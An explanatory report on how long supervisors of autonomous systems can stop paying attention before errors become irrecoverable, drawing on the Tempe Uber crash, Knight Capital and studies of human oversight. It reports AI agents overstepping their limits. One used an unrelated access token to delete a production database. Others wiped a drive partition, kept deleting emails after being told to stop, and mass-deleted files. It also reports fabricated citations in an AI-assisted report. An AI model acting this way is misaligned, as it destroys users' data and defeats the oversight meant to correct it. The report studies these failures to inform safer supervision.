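# How long human supervisors of autonomous AI can lapse before errors become irrecoverable

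## What must happen between an AI system's error and the point of no return?

Autonomous systems carry out tasks for minutes or hours without step-by-step human instruction. They include automated cars, aircraft autopilots, trading programs, chemical plant controllers and AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that pursue a goal by choosing and using software tools. Many of these systems have a supervisor, a person whose job is to watch the system and step in when it errs. A lapse is any period in which the supervisor is not attending to what matters in the system's behaviour. A supervisor can lapse while sitting at the controls, awake but busy with something else.

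Most lapses in supervision do no damage because nothing goes wrong during them. When something does, the outcome depends on how fast the error becomes permanent, how long the supervisor needs to understand the situation again, and how quickly the machine can stop. A supervisor has all afternoon to correct an agent's mistake in an unsent draft, but only a few seconds to stop a self-driving car heading for a pedestrian.

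### Approving each action, or watching and interrupting

A supervisor can oversee an AI system in two ways. In the first, the machine stops at a checkpoint, where it waits for a person's approval before acting. In the second, the machine acts without waiting for approval, while the supervisor watches and interrupts when necessary. Policy documents usually call the first "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop". *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani et al., 2021) cites European ethics guidelines that list both as ways to achieve human oversight, and argues that a person's mere presence in one fixed role does not keep that person in control.

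How long a supervisor can safely lapse depends heavily on whether the machine waits for approval or acts by default. A lapse at a checkpoint only delays the work, but if the machine acts by default, an error continues while the supervisor isn't paying attention.

A checkpoint protects people only if the person approving an action actually judges it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes jobs in which a person approves a decision that the computer has in effect already made, which adds only a "veneer of human oversight". It also describes machines that run too fast for any human to supervise, such as engine fuel pumps. Engineers control those by setting limits in advance and having software enforce them. This works when designers can describe every relevant situation beforehand, but it gets much harder for a system whose tasks and surroundings keep changing.

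AI agents fit that last description. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and argue that agents reduce the time a human operator has to intervene. When one agent hands work to another, activity speeds up, and less time passes between a failure and its consequences. The operator also becomes less aware of what the system is doing. Richard and colleagues base this argument on reasoning, not measurement, and leave it to later research to determine whether people can supervise such systems.

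### Situation awareness and being out of the loop

A person who looks back at the screen after a lapse does not immediately have what psychologists call situation awareness, the knowledge of what is going on. IEEE's overview *Situational Awareness* credits the formal definition to the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, who published it in 1995. It has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. If an agent is deleting files, for example, its supervisor perceives that a deletion command is running, comprehends that the folder holds live customer records rather than test copies, and projects that the backups will be deleted next. A supervisor who has reached only the first level knows the command is running but has no reason to stop it.

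A supervisor who has lost track of what the automation is doing and why is "out of the loop". The phrase is common, but Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) found no agreement on its meaning in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*. They proposed definitions for driving based on whether the driver has physical control of the vehicle and how much monitoring the situation requires and allows. Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's consultancy, split the problem into detecting that the system has failed and working out what state it is in.

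A lapse ends when the supervisor's attention returns, but the supervisor remains out of the loop until he or she understands the situation again. Some supervisors start out of the loop without having lapsed. For example, an operator in a remote call centre who takes over a car in difficulty has to find out what is wrong before intervening. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* treats this delay as a potential hazard in itself.

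### The timing condition

After the error begins, the supervisor must start paying attention again, understand the situation, decide what to do, and act. The machine must then receive the command and stop doing harm. All of this must happen before the point of no return, after which nobody can prevent or fully undo the harm.

The time from the start of the error to the point of no return is the recovery window. Recovery time is what the supervisor needs, once attention has returned, to understand, decide and act. Stop delay is the time between the supervisor's command and the machine's ceasing to do harm. A supervisor can prevent the harm if

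remaining lapse + recovery time + stop delay ≤ recovery window

where "remaining lapse" means the part of the lapse that is still to run when the error begins. Rearranged, the same condition gives the tolerable lapse:

tolerable lapse = recovery window − recovery time − stop delay

Suppose an error becomes permanent after 60 seconds, the supervisor needs 10 seconds to recover, and the machine takes 5 seconds to stop. The supervisor can then lapse for at most 45 seconds.

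Suppose this supervisor looks away for a full minute. If the error begins 20 seconds into the lapse, 40 seconds of inattention remain, and the machine stops 55 seconds after the error began, with 5 seconds to spare. If the error begins 5 seconds into the lapse, 55 seconds of inattention remain, the machine stops after 70 seconds, and the harm is permanent. Time spent looking away before the error begins does not use up any of the window, which is why people so often get away with long lapses. But a supervisor cannot know in advance when an error will begin. In the worst case, it begins as soon as the supervisor looks away and the whole lapse counts against the window, so only a lapse of 45 seconds or less is safe no matter when the error begins.

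If the window shrinks to 9 seconds, the time one AI agent took to delete a database, and the other figures stay the same, the tolerable lapse becomes 9 − 10 − 5, or minus 6 seconds. Better attention cannot solve this, because even a supervisor who never looked away would be 6 seconds late. Either the person must recover faster, the machine must stop faster, the error must take longer to become permanent, or the machine must wait for approval before it acts.

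The calculation uses a fixed recovery time, though recovery may take longer after a longer lapse. It also treats harm as all or nothing, though a late intervention can still make an accident less severe.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's procedures required the supervisor in the driver's seat to watch the road and the system, with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's sensor data and an inward-facing camera. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

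| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian for the first time; classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision; holds back braking for one second; gives no alert | Still looking down |
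| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the supervisor takes the wheel | Begins to steer left |

The supervisor had put her phone at the bottom of the console, and its records show that it streamed a television show throughout the trip. The pedestrian was in the car's sensor data for more than five seconds, but the software never predicted her path correctly. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it treated her as a new, stationary object or as traffic moving along the next lane. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

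The recovery window was 5.6 seconds, counting the error from the first detection. The supervisor's attention returned about 1 second before impact, so her lapse took up about 4.6 seconds of the window. The NTSB put the time needed to brake to a halt at 2.1 seconds. The lapse and the braking time add up to about 6.7 seconds, which is longer than the window even without allowing her any time to understand and react.

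The 2.1 seconds is a cautious estimate, because a braking car takes longer to reach the same spot. At the braking force the Tempe police measured on that road, a car doing 44 mph stops in roughly 70 feet, a distance it would cover in about 1.1 seconds without braking (arithmetic from the NTSB's figures). Even by this more generous estimate, she looked up at about the last moment when full braking could have stopped the car, and she would have had to brake instantly.

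The fatal glance lasted about 5 seconds, which was not long for that trip. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road, and nothing happened. The fatal glance began roughly 0.4 seconds before the car first detected the pedestrian, so nearly all of it fell inside the window, which is very close to the worst case described above.

The NTSB thought an attentive supervisor would likely have prevented the death. Its investigators acknowledged that a driver coming out of the preceding curve might not have noticed the pedestrian until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact, and they estimated that an attentive person would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to detect her and begin to respond. In *Death By Uber 3*, human factors consultant Marc Green disagrees, objecting that the Tempe police judged the supervisor by the reactions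 of ordinary drivers, although people who monitor reliable automation respond more slowly. He cites a simulator experiment by Merat and Jamson in which people driving manually took about 0.9 seconds to respond to a vehicle pulling in from the side, and people supervising a highly automated car took about 2.4 seconds.

The disagreement is largely about which recovery time to use in the condition. With 2.4 seconds, counted from the end of the curve, the tolerable lapse is 3.9 − 2.4 − 2.1, or minus 0.6 seconds, so Green is right that looking at the road would not have been enough to stop the car in time. But slowing the car could have been enough to avoid the pedestrian. Volvo, which built the car, simulated how its factory-fitted emergency braking would have handled the situation. Braking that began 1.4 seconds before impact avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, because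 the slower car gave her time to walk clear, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. A supervisor with Green's 2.4-second response would have reached the brake at about the same moment. The margin was thin, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and a human foot builds up braking force more slowly than a machine. Still, the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive supervisor could probably have avoided the crash "or mitigate[d] the impact" is better supported than Green's estimate that the odds were very low. Green grants that the odds would have been higher had the supervisor been looking.

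The car did little to bring her attention back. For more than four seconds its classification of the pedestrian kept changing, but nothing on the supervisor's display or in the cabin showed anything unusual. An error that produces no visible failure or warning is a silent error. When the software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back the brakes for a second and did not sound an alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had added that pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, and it relied on the supervisor to act in the meantime.

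Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning whenever its own system was driving, to prevent interference between the two sets of radar. In Volvo's simulation, that warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. If the supervisor had looked up at once, the remaining lapse would have shrunk from 4.6 seconds to 3.1. Whether that would have saved the pedestrian depends on recovery time. If the supervisor had responded in one second, her foot would have been on the brake 1.5 seconds before impact, probably early enough. But when the system alerted her that it was disengaging about 19 minutes earlier, she took 3 seconds to take control, which would have been too slow.

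The same condition applies to a person supervising a software agent, though the times measured in Tempe do not, because they depend on the car's speed and the grip of its tyres. In Tempe, the pedestrian was visible through the windscreen whether or not the software had identified her correctly. But someone supervising an AI agent often has only the agent's own log to go by, and if the agent has logged a mistaken action as a success, reading the log more closely may not reveal the error.

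## How quickly do errors by autonomous systems become irrecoverable?

In the Tempe crash, the car's speed limited the recovery window to less than six seconds. When a software agent errs, the window depends on what it destroys, whether a copy survives, and whether anyone knows about the copy. Known cases range from a database deletion that took nine seconds to a vending business that an AI agent drove into insolvency over three weeks.

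Much of the difference in speed comes from how the harm builds up. Some errors do all their damage in one irreversible act, such as deleting a database. Others do a little damage with each action, as when a faulty trading program buys unwanted shares thousands of times a minute. A hidden error, such as a security flaw that ends up in many websites, does no visible damage at first but spreads through later work.

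What a supervisor can achieve by returning late depends on which of these patterns the error follows. If the error was a single irreversible act, the supervisor can no longer prevent the harm. If the error was hidden, the machine has usually finished the faulty work by the time someone discovers it, so stopping the machine does not remove the error. A late stop helps only if the machine is still adding to the harm.

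### One irreversible act

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On the afternoon of 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live production database those businesses relied on. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the events the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

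The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, which developers use for testing. When it ran into a credentials problem, it set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also be used to delete production data. The agent then sent Railway a single command to delete the volume. Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation, which also deleted the volume's backups because they were stored on the same volume.

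Crane says the deletion took nine seconds, but not whether that includes the agent's search for a token. If the search came before the nine seconds, a supervisor reading along would have had slightly longer to intervene, but would have had to realise that a token for managing domains could delete a database, which Crane himself did not know. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, but a model's later explanation of an action is weak evidence of why it acted.

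Crane noticed quickly and within 10 minutes had alerted Railway's chief executive and head of solutions on the social network X. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data, and the newest backup he could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

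On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. ABC News's Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes him as saying that Railway's chief executive stepped in "the moment he found out" and had the data restored within 30 minutes. That is hard to reconcile with Crane's Saturday post, which already quotes a reply from the chief executive. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company keeps separate off-site backups for disasters such as hardware failure. The agent's command had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface.

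The deletion could be stopped only within nine seconds, but there was much more time to prevent the harm it caused. The data remained recoverable throughout, and the harm to Saturday's rental customers became irrecoverable only when they reached the counter the morning after the deletion. The restoration took half an hour, so if Railway had begun it on Friday evening, the rental businesses would probably have opened with complete records. Most of the lasting harm therefore came from the delay in restoring the data from an existing backup.

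Other victims had no such backup. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 reported incidents. In one, a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear the cache of a single project, and the agent deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the files largely failed.

Some actions are irreversible even when no files are lost. At a financial services firm, someone tricked an agent into exporting 45,000 customer records by phrasing the request as routine administration. No person had to approve the export, and the system logged it only after the data had left. Restoring a backup does not take the records back from whoever received them. In another incident that Wang and colleagues collected, an agent testing a gym's booking system removed a member from a waiting list, then reported that it could not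 restore the member's place.

Acts like these are already finished by the time a supervisor issues a stop command. Faster reactions would not have helped much, because each act takes seconds or less. A person can make a difference only before the system acts, or afterwards if a copy exists and somebody looks for it.

### Harm that accumulates with each action

A supervisor who returns while an agent is deleting files one by one can still save the rest. In September 2026, a developer claimed on Reddit that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported the claim, which comes from a single post the developer has since deleted. If the figures are right, the agent averaged about 468 deletions a second.

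The timing condition treats harm as all or nothing, which does not fit this case. If harm builds up at a steady rate and the error begins during a lapse, a better description is

harm = rate × (remaining lapse + recovery time + stop delay)

until there is nothing left to damage. Suppose a supervisor needs 10 seconds to recover and the agent takes 5 seconds to stop. At 468 files a second, even a supervisor who was watching from the start would lose about 7,000 files. If 30 seconds of a lapse remained when the deletions began, the loss would rise to about 21,000, and with 60 seconds remaining it would be about 35,000. Only a supervisor who returned after 88 seconds or more would be too late to save anything. Each file has its own point of no return, so there is no single moment at which stopping becomes pointless until the last file is about to go.

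The same arithmetic applies to money, and one of the best-documented examples predates today's AI agents. Knight Capital was a brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, bought and sold unwanted shares for about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, reconstructed the morning's events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

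Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that made the function stop when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, they activated Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

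The first sign came at roughly 8:01 a.m., about an hour and a half before the market opened, when orders for the pre-market session caused one of Knight's systems to start sending automatic emails to a group of staff. The emails named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30, the system had sent 97 of them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff generally did not review them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them to find the fault afterwards.

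The faulty trading began at 9:30, and senior staff noticed almost at once that a large position was building in one of the firm's accounts. They could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account also collected trades from other sources. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not show the account's limit, and lagged when trading was heavy. No automatic control enforced the $2 million limit. At the morning's average rate, the router would have passed it in about one second (calculated from the SEC's figures).

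Knight's technicians searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, so incoming orders activated Power Peg on those servers too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, the router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares in 154 stocks.

Nearly all of those trades were permanent. The San Francisco radio station KALW (2012) reported by 3:55 that afternoon that the New York Stock Exchange was cancelling trades in six stocks. The exchanges had little discretion. The SEC's chair said in a statement published by the law firm CMS (2012) that "clearly defined rules" guided them in deciding which trades they could break.

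The size of the loss took longer to become fixed. Knight still held billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions, and its own buying had pushed up the price of many of the shares. The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) reports that the losses appear to have come when the firm had to resell those shares at lower prices. Knight said the next day, in a statement carried by Finextra's *Knight Capital blames tech glitch for stock market chaos*, that it had traded out of the whole position at a loss of about $440 million. The SEC later put the figure at more than $460 million.

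Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. It did not build up evenly, because the failed fix produced more faulty orders and the final cost depended on the later sales. But if Knight had stopped the system after 15 minutes, it would have had a much smaller position to sell.

Inattention explains only the first part of this failure. Knight's staff lapsed between 8:01 and 9:30, when acting on the emails could have prevented all of the loss. After that, they were watching, and they spent the 45 minutes working out what was wrong. When harm accumulates, a minute of diagnosis with the machine still running allows as much harm as a minute of inattention, so the supervisor does better to stop the machine before looking for the cause.

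The router generally handled at least one percent of trading in US-listed shares, so switching it off would also have interrupted legitimate business. Someone had to judge whether the anomaly was serious enough to justify a shutdown, and Knight had given its staff no procedure for deciding this. The SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

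AI agents can follow the same pattern at very different speeds, so Knight's 45 minutes are a poor guide to how long their supervisors have. One agent deleted more than 200 emails despite its owner's repeated commands to stop. In another incident that Wang and colleagues studied, an Australian telecoms company's incident-management bot kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Halting the bot did not recall the technicians already on the road.

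In one of the slower cases, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly talked it into cutting prices and giving away stock. It set prices to zero and bought items including a live fish, until the venture went broke. A supervisor who checked the accounts daily would have had many chances to step in and save the remaining money.

### Hidden errors that spread through later work

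The service Lovable uses an AI agent to build websites and apps. The agent wrote an access check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones, and nothing in the building or publishing process caught the mistake. According to Wang and colleagues, more than 170 apps went out with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

Switching off the agent would have prevented further copies of the flaw, but someone would still have had to find and repair each app that already contained it. The time available for recovery differs from app to app. It ends when an outsider takes the data, and the supervisor may never learn that this has happened. Late discovery still helps because people can repair the apps that nobody has yet exploited.

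An AI system can introduce hidden errors even when it has little autonomy. The consultancy Deloitte used a language model to help prepare a report for an Australian government department, which paid A$440,000 for it. The report contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found them after publication. The references looked real, so a reader would not have noticed the problem without checking them.

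Knight's missing code was also a hidden error until the market opened. A second technician comparing the eight servers could have found the problem in the days after the faulty installation, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the event. Knight had already had a similar warning in October 2011. After a weekend test, one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data, which generated real price quotes when trading began on Monday morning. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

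A hidden error is often easiest to fix when a supervisor has the least reason to look for it. At Knight Capital, the fault could sit on a server overnight without costing anything, then cost millions of dollars within minutes of the market opening. Someone watching only for unusual trades would have missed the hours when the fault could have been fixed before it caused any losses.

### Four timelines compared

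The table below gives the timing of the four cases with the clearest sequence of events. The people affected reported the times for PocketOS and the deleted files, while the SEC established those for Knight in an investigation.

| Case | When the error began | When someone noticed | When harm became permanent | When the machine stopped or people repaired the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database (April 2026) | Friday afternoon | Within 10 minutes | Data: never; disrupted rentals: Saturday morning | Deletion ended after 9 seconds; Railway had restored the data by Sunday |
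| Claude Code file deletion (September 2026, claimed) | First wrongful deletion | Unconfirmed | With each file, unless a copy existed | Deletion ended after 103 seconds |
| Knight Capital (August 2012) | Faulty installation in late July; faulty trading from 9:30 a.m. on 1 August | At about 9:30 a.m.; nobody acted on emails sent from 8:01 | With nearly every trade | About 10:15 a.m. |
| Lovable access check (reported 2026) | When the agent wrote the check | After the apps went out | When an outsider took exposed data | Separately for each app |

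The speed at which an autonomous system acts poorly predicts the final damage. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds and got all the data back, while Knight had almost an hour and a half of warning and lost more than $460 million. In both cases, a remedy was available well before anyone used it. Railway had the off-site backup, and Knight's staff had the emails.

The length of the recovery window also depends on when the error is taken to start. Knight had at least a night to prevent every loss if the window starts at the faulty installation, 89 minutes if it starts at the first email, and no time if it starts at the first faulty trade. Measuring from the first visible damage will make people look more helpless than they were, and measuring from the original mistake will make them look more negligent, because they may have had no practical way of knowing about it.

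### Late interventions in reported incidents

Wang and colleagues studied a broader sample than the handful of well-known cases, which are too few to show which of these failures are common. They used two public collections of news about AI failures, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for incidents that involved known agent products, that the collections had tagged as "agentic", or that had "agent" or "bot" in the title. Removing duplicates left 950 candidates. They then excluded 255 in which the system was not an agent, no failure had occurred, or the failure did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it, which left 695 incidents.

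Two of the researchers first described what had broken down in each of 200 of these incidents. They grouped the descriptions and revised the groups more than sixteen times, ending with 12 types of failure. An incident could belong to several types. They also coded each incident as low autonomy, if the user took part in each contribution the system made, or high autonomy, if the system took the lead and the user only delegated, approved or observed. To test the scheme, they independently coded the same 139 incidents. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the types of failure.

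Four of the types concern what happens after an error:

| Type of failure | Incidents (of 695) | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| The failure was visible, but too late for anyone to stop it taking effect | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Someone tried to stop the system or take over, and failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
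| Those affected could not undo or properly repair the harm | 42 | 22 | 20 |

These counts cover only reported incidents, so they don't measure how often agents fail in use. Severe and unusual events are more likely to make the news, and a company that catches an error internally has little reason to publicise it. The search also missed some cases. When the researchers checked 280 of the records they had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that about 230 are missing overall (our calculation).

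The contrast is most striking in the second row, where 54 of the 60 incidents involved high autonomy, compared with 242 of all 695 incidents. The PocketOS case, which Wang and colleagues use as an example of this type, fits the pattern. But the definitions account for some of the contrast. A system counts as highly autonomous partly because it acts between the moments when a person is involved, which also leaves people without time to intervene. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer technology. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences between their counts.

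The figures for irreparable harm need care, because the first reports of an incident may appear before anyone knows whether the damage can be repaired. Tom's Hardware first reported that Railway was apparently unable to recover PocketOS's database, then updated that account in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026). Wang and colleagues describe the deletion but not the recovery, so a reader could easily mistake the case for a permanent loss. Their classification still holds, because nobody had time to stop the deletion.

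Researchers also cannot use the two collections to work out how long recovery windows usually are, because neither records how many actions the system took after the last human input, whether the system had to pass a checkpoint, or whether anyone could undo the result. Until the collections include this information, researchers have to reconstruct each window by hand from news reports, company statements and, in rare cases such as Knight's, an official investigation.

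## Why do supervisors lapse, and what keeps them attentive?

Supervisors stop attending to a machine for different reasons, so their lapses call for different remedies. The supervisor in Tempe, who was streaming a television show, needed a different remedy from the staff at Knight Capital, who did not act on the emails about the faulty router. Some supervisors lose attention during a long watch. Some stop checking because it seems pointless when the machine keeps succeeding. Others deliberately turn to other work they have to do. Still others keep looking at the machine's output, and even test it, without judging whether it is right.

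Supervisors who have turned away can still turn back, but those who look at the work without judging it believe they are already supervising, so their lapse may last until the work is finished.

### Fading attention

In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why radar operators missed signals. He had people watch the hand of a rigged clock for two hours and report irregular movements. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. More recent versions of the experiment found a similar decline after 15 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot’s Limits*.

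People may detect fewer signals over time because they have become worse at telling real signals from false ones, or because they have become less willing to report them. Signal detection theory, a statistical framework for such experiments, separates these two causes. Someone who has seen almost no signals for half an hour may come to expect none, and so want stronger evidence before reporting one. To find out which has changed, an experimenter has to count false alarms as well as detections. If both fall, the watcher has probably become more reluctant to report. If only detections fall, the watcher has become worse at telling real signals from false ones.

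Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of people supervising a coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. By default, Claude Code asked for permission before it ran a command. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one of these prompts with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

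The drop in refusals from 17% to 5% looks like a steep vigilance decrement, but the study's design leaves room for doubt. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who click quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Anthropic does not report how often testers refused safe commands, so we can't tell whether they had stopped noticing danger or become reluctant to refuse. Testers also had none of their own projects at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check. Fatigue can explain the drop, but not why testers who were still fresh approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

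### Complacency after repeated success

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, drove under a truck trailer that was crossing the highway, killing its driver, Joshua Brown. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) is the official report on the crash. The car's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay ready to take over, was active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. Wang and colleagues write that Brown's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

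His last recorded action was to raise the set speed to 74 mph, less than two minutes before impact. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, found that he neither braked nor steered. The trailer should have been visible for at least seven seconds.

Seven seconds is longer than the window in Tempe, but the Tesla was going much faster. If it braked as hard as the Tempe car could, it would have needed about 3.5 seconds to stop (scaled from the NTSB's Tempe figure). Green cites a 2.4-second response for people supervising an automated car, so the tolerable lapse was 7 − 2.4 − 3.5, or about 1.1 seconds. Based on stopping distance instead of stopping time, it was a little under 3 seconds.

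Brown had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes, although the car repeatedly prompted him to hold it. This does not prove that his eyes were off the road, but it shows how he normally drove with Autopilot on, rather than a single badly timed glance. He had used the system regularly in the months since its release and had posted videos praising it. Wang and colleagues conclude that he formed this habit over months in which the system performed as expected. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield combined with Brown's inattention. It also found that Autopilot's design permitted his overreliance and "allowed prolonged disengagement", as New Equipment Digest reported.

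NASA found the same problem in airline cockpits decades earlier. Stephen Casner, a research psychologist there, told Scientific American that pilots had trouble following what the automation was doing, and that watching a system that performs well is very tiring. Pilots found the automation harder to monitor as it became more reliable. Drivers seem to have the same difficulty, but less time to recover from a lapse. Casner points out that a pilot eight miles up usually has several minutes to re-engage, while a driver may have one second.

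### Leaving the agent to work

Much of the appeal of an AI agent is that nobody has to watch it. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One scrolled through YouTube while OpenAI's coding agent Codex worked in the background. Another would give an agent an instruction, do something else, and come back to inspect what it had built. Some knew they weren't paying attention, and one said the problem was discipline rather than awareness.

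How long such absences can last depends on how long agents run between human inputs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured this in Claude Code by turn. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes in late September 2025. A turn's length limits how long a user can lapse within it but doesn't measure actual lapses, because some users watch throughout. Even the median turn is five times as long as the nine seconds it took to delete PocketOS's database. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, each user instruction set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more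 than 100.

People also give the AI more autonomy as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose over the same range of experience, from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a sign that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble.

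That may be true of some, but the interruptions are weak evidence of it. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad one, so anyone who gives up approvals will have more reason to interrupt. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the most common category, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither category shows how often a user caught a harmful error in time. The Decoder concluded more sceptically from the same data that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

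### Approving without reading

At a checkpoint, the agent waits until the supervisor returns, so such absences should be harmless. But a supervisor who answers dozens of prompts a day may stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most commands are safe and a careful reader would approve most of them too. Anthropic contrasts it with the 39% of the agent's plans that users reject, but people often reject a plan because they want something different, not because they've spotted a danger. The planted command is better evidence because every approval of it was a mistake.

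Users' self-reports agree with that experiment. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. In Claude Code, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

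Even an attentive supervisor may have no basis for a decision if the approval prompt doesn't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, with some overlap, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

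### Looking without evaluating

Dissanayake and colleagues studied what people do when they have time and a reason to check, in an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, visibly failed in another, and contained a silent defect in the third, meaning that it passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, and they decided when the work was finished. After the first round, they saw how their three solutions had done.

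Participants resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, which had one missing result. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high after failures as after successes. In the first round, it averaged 4.12 when they missed the defect and 4.30 when they resolved it.

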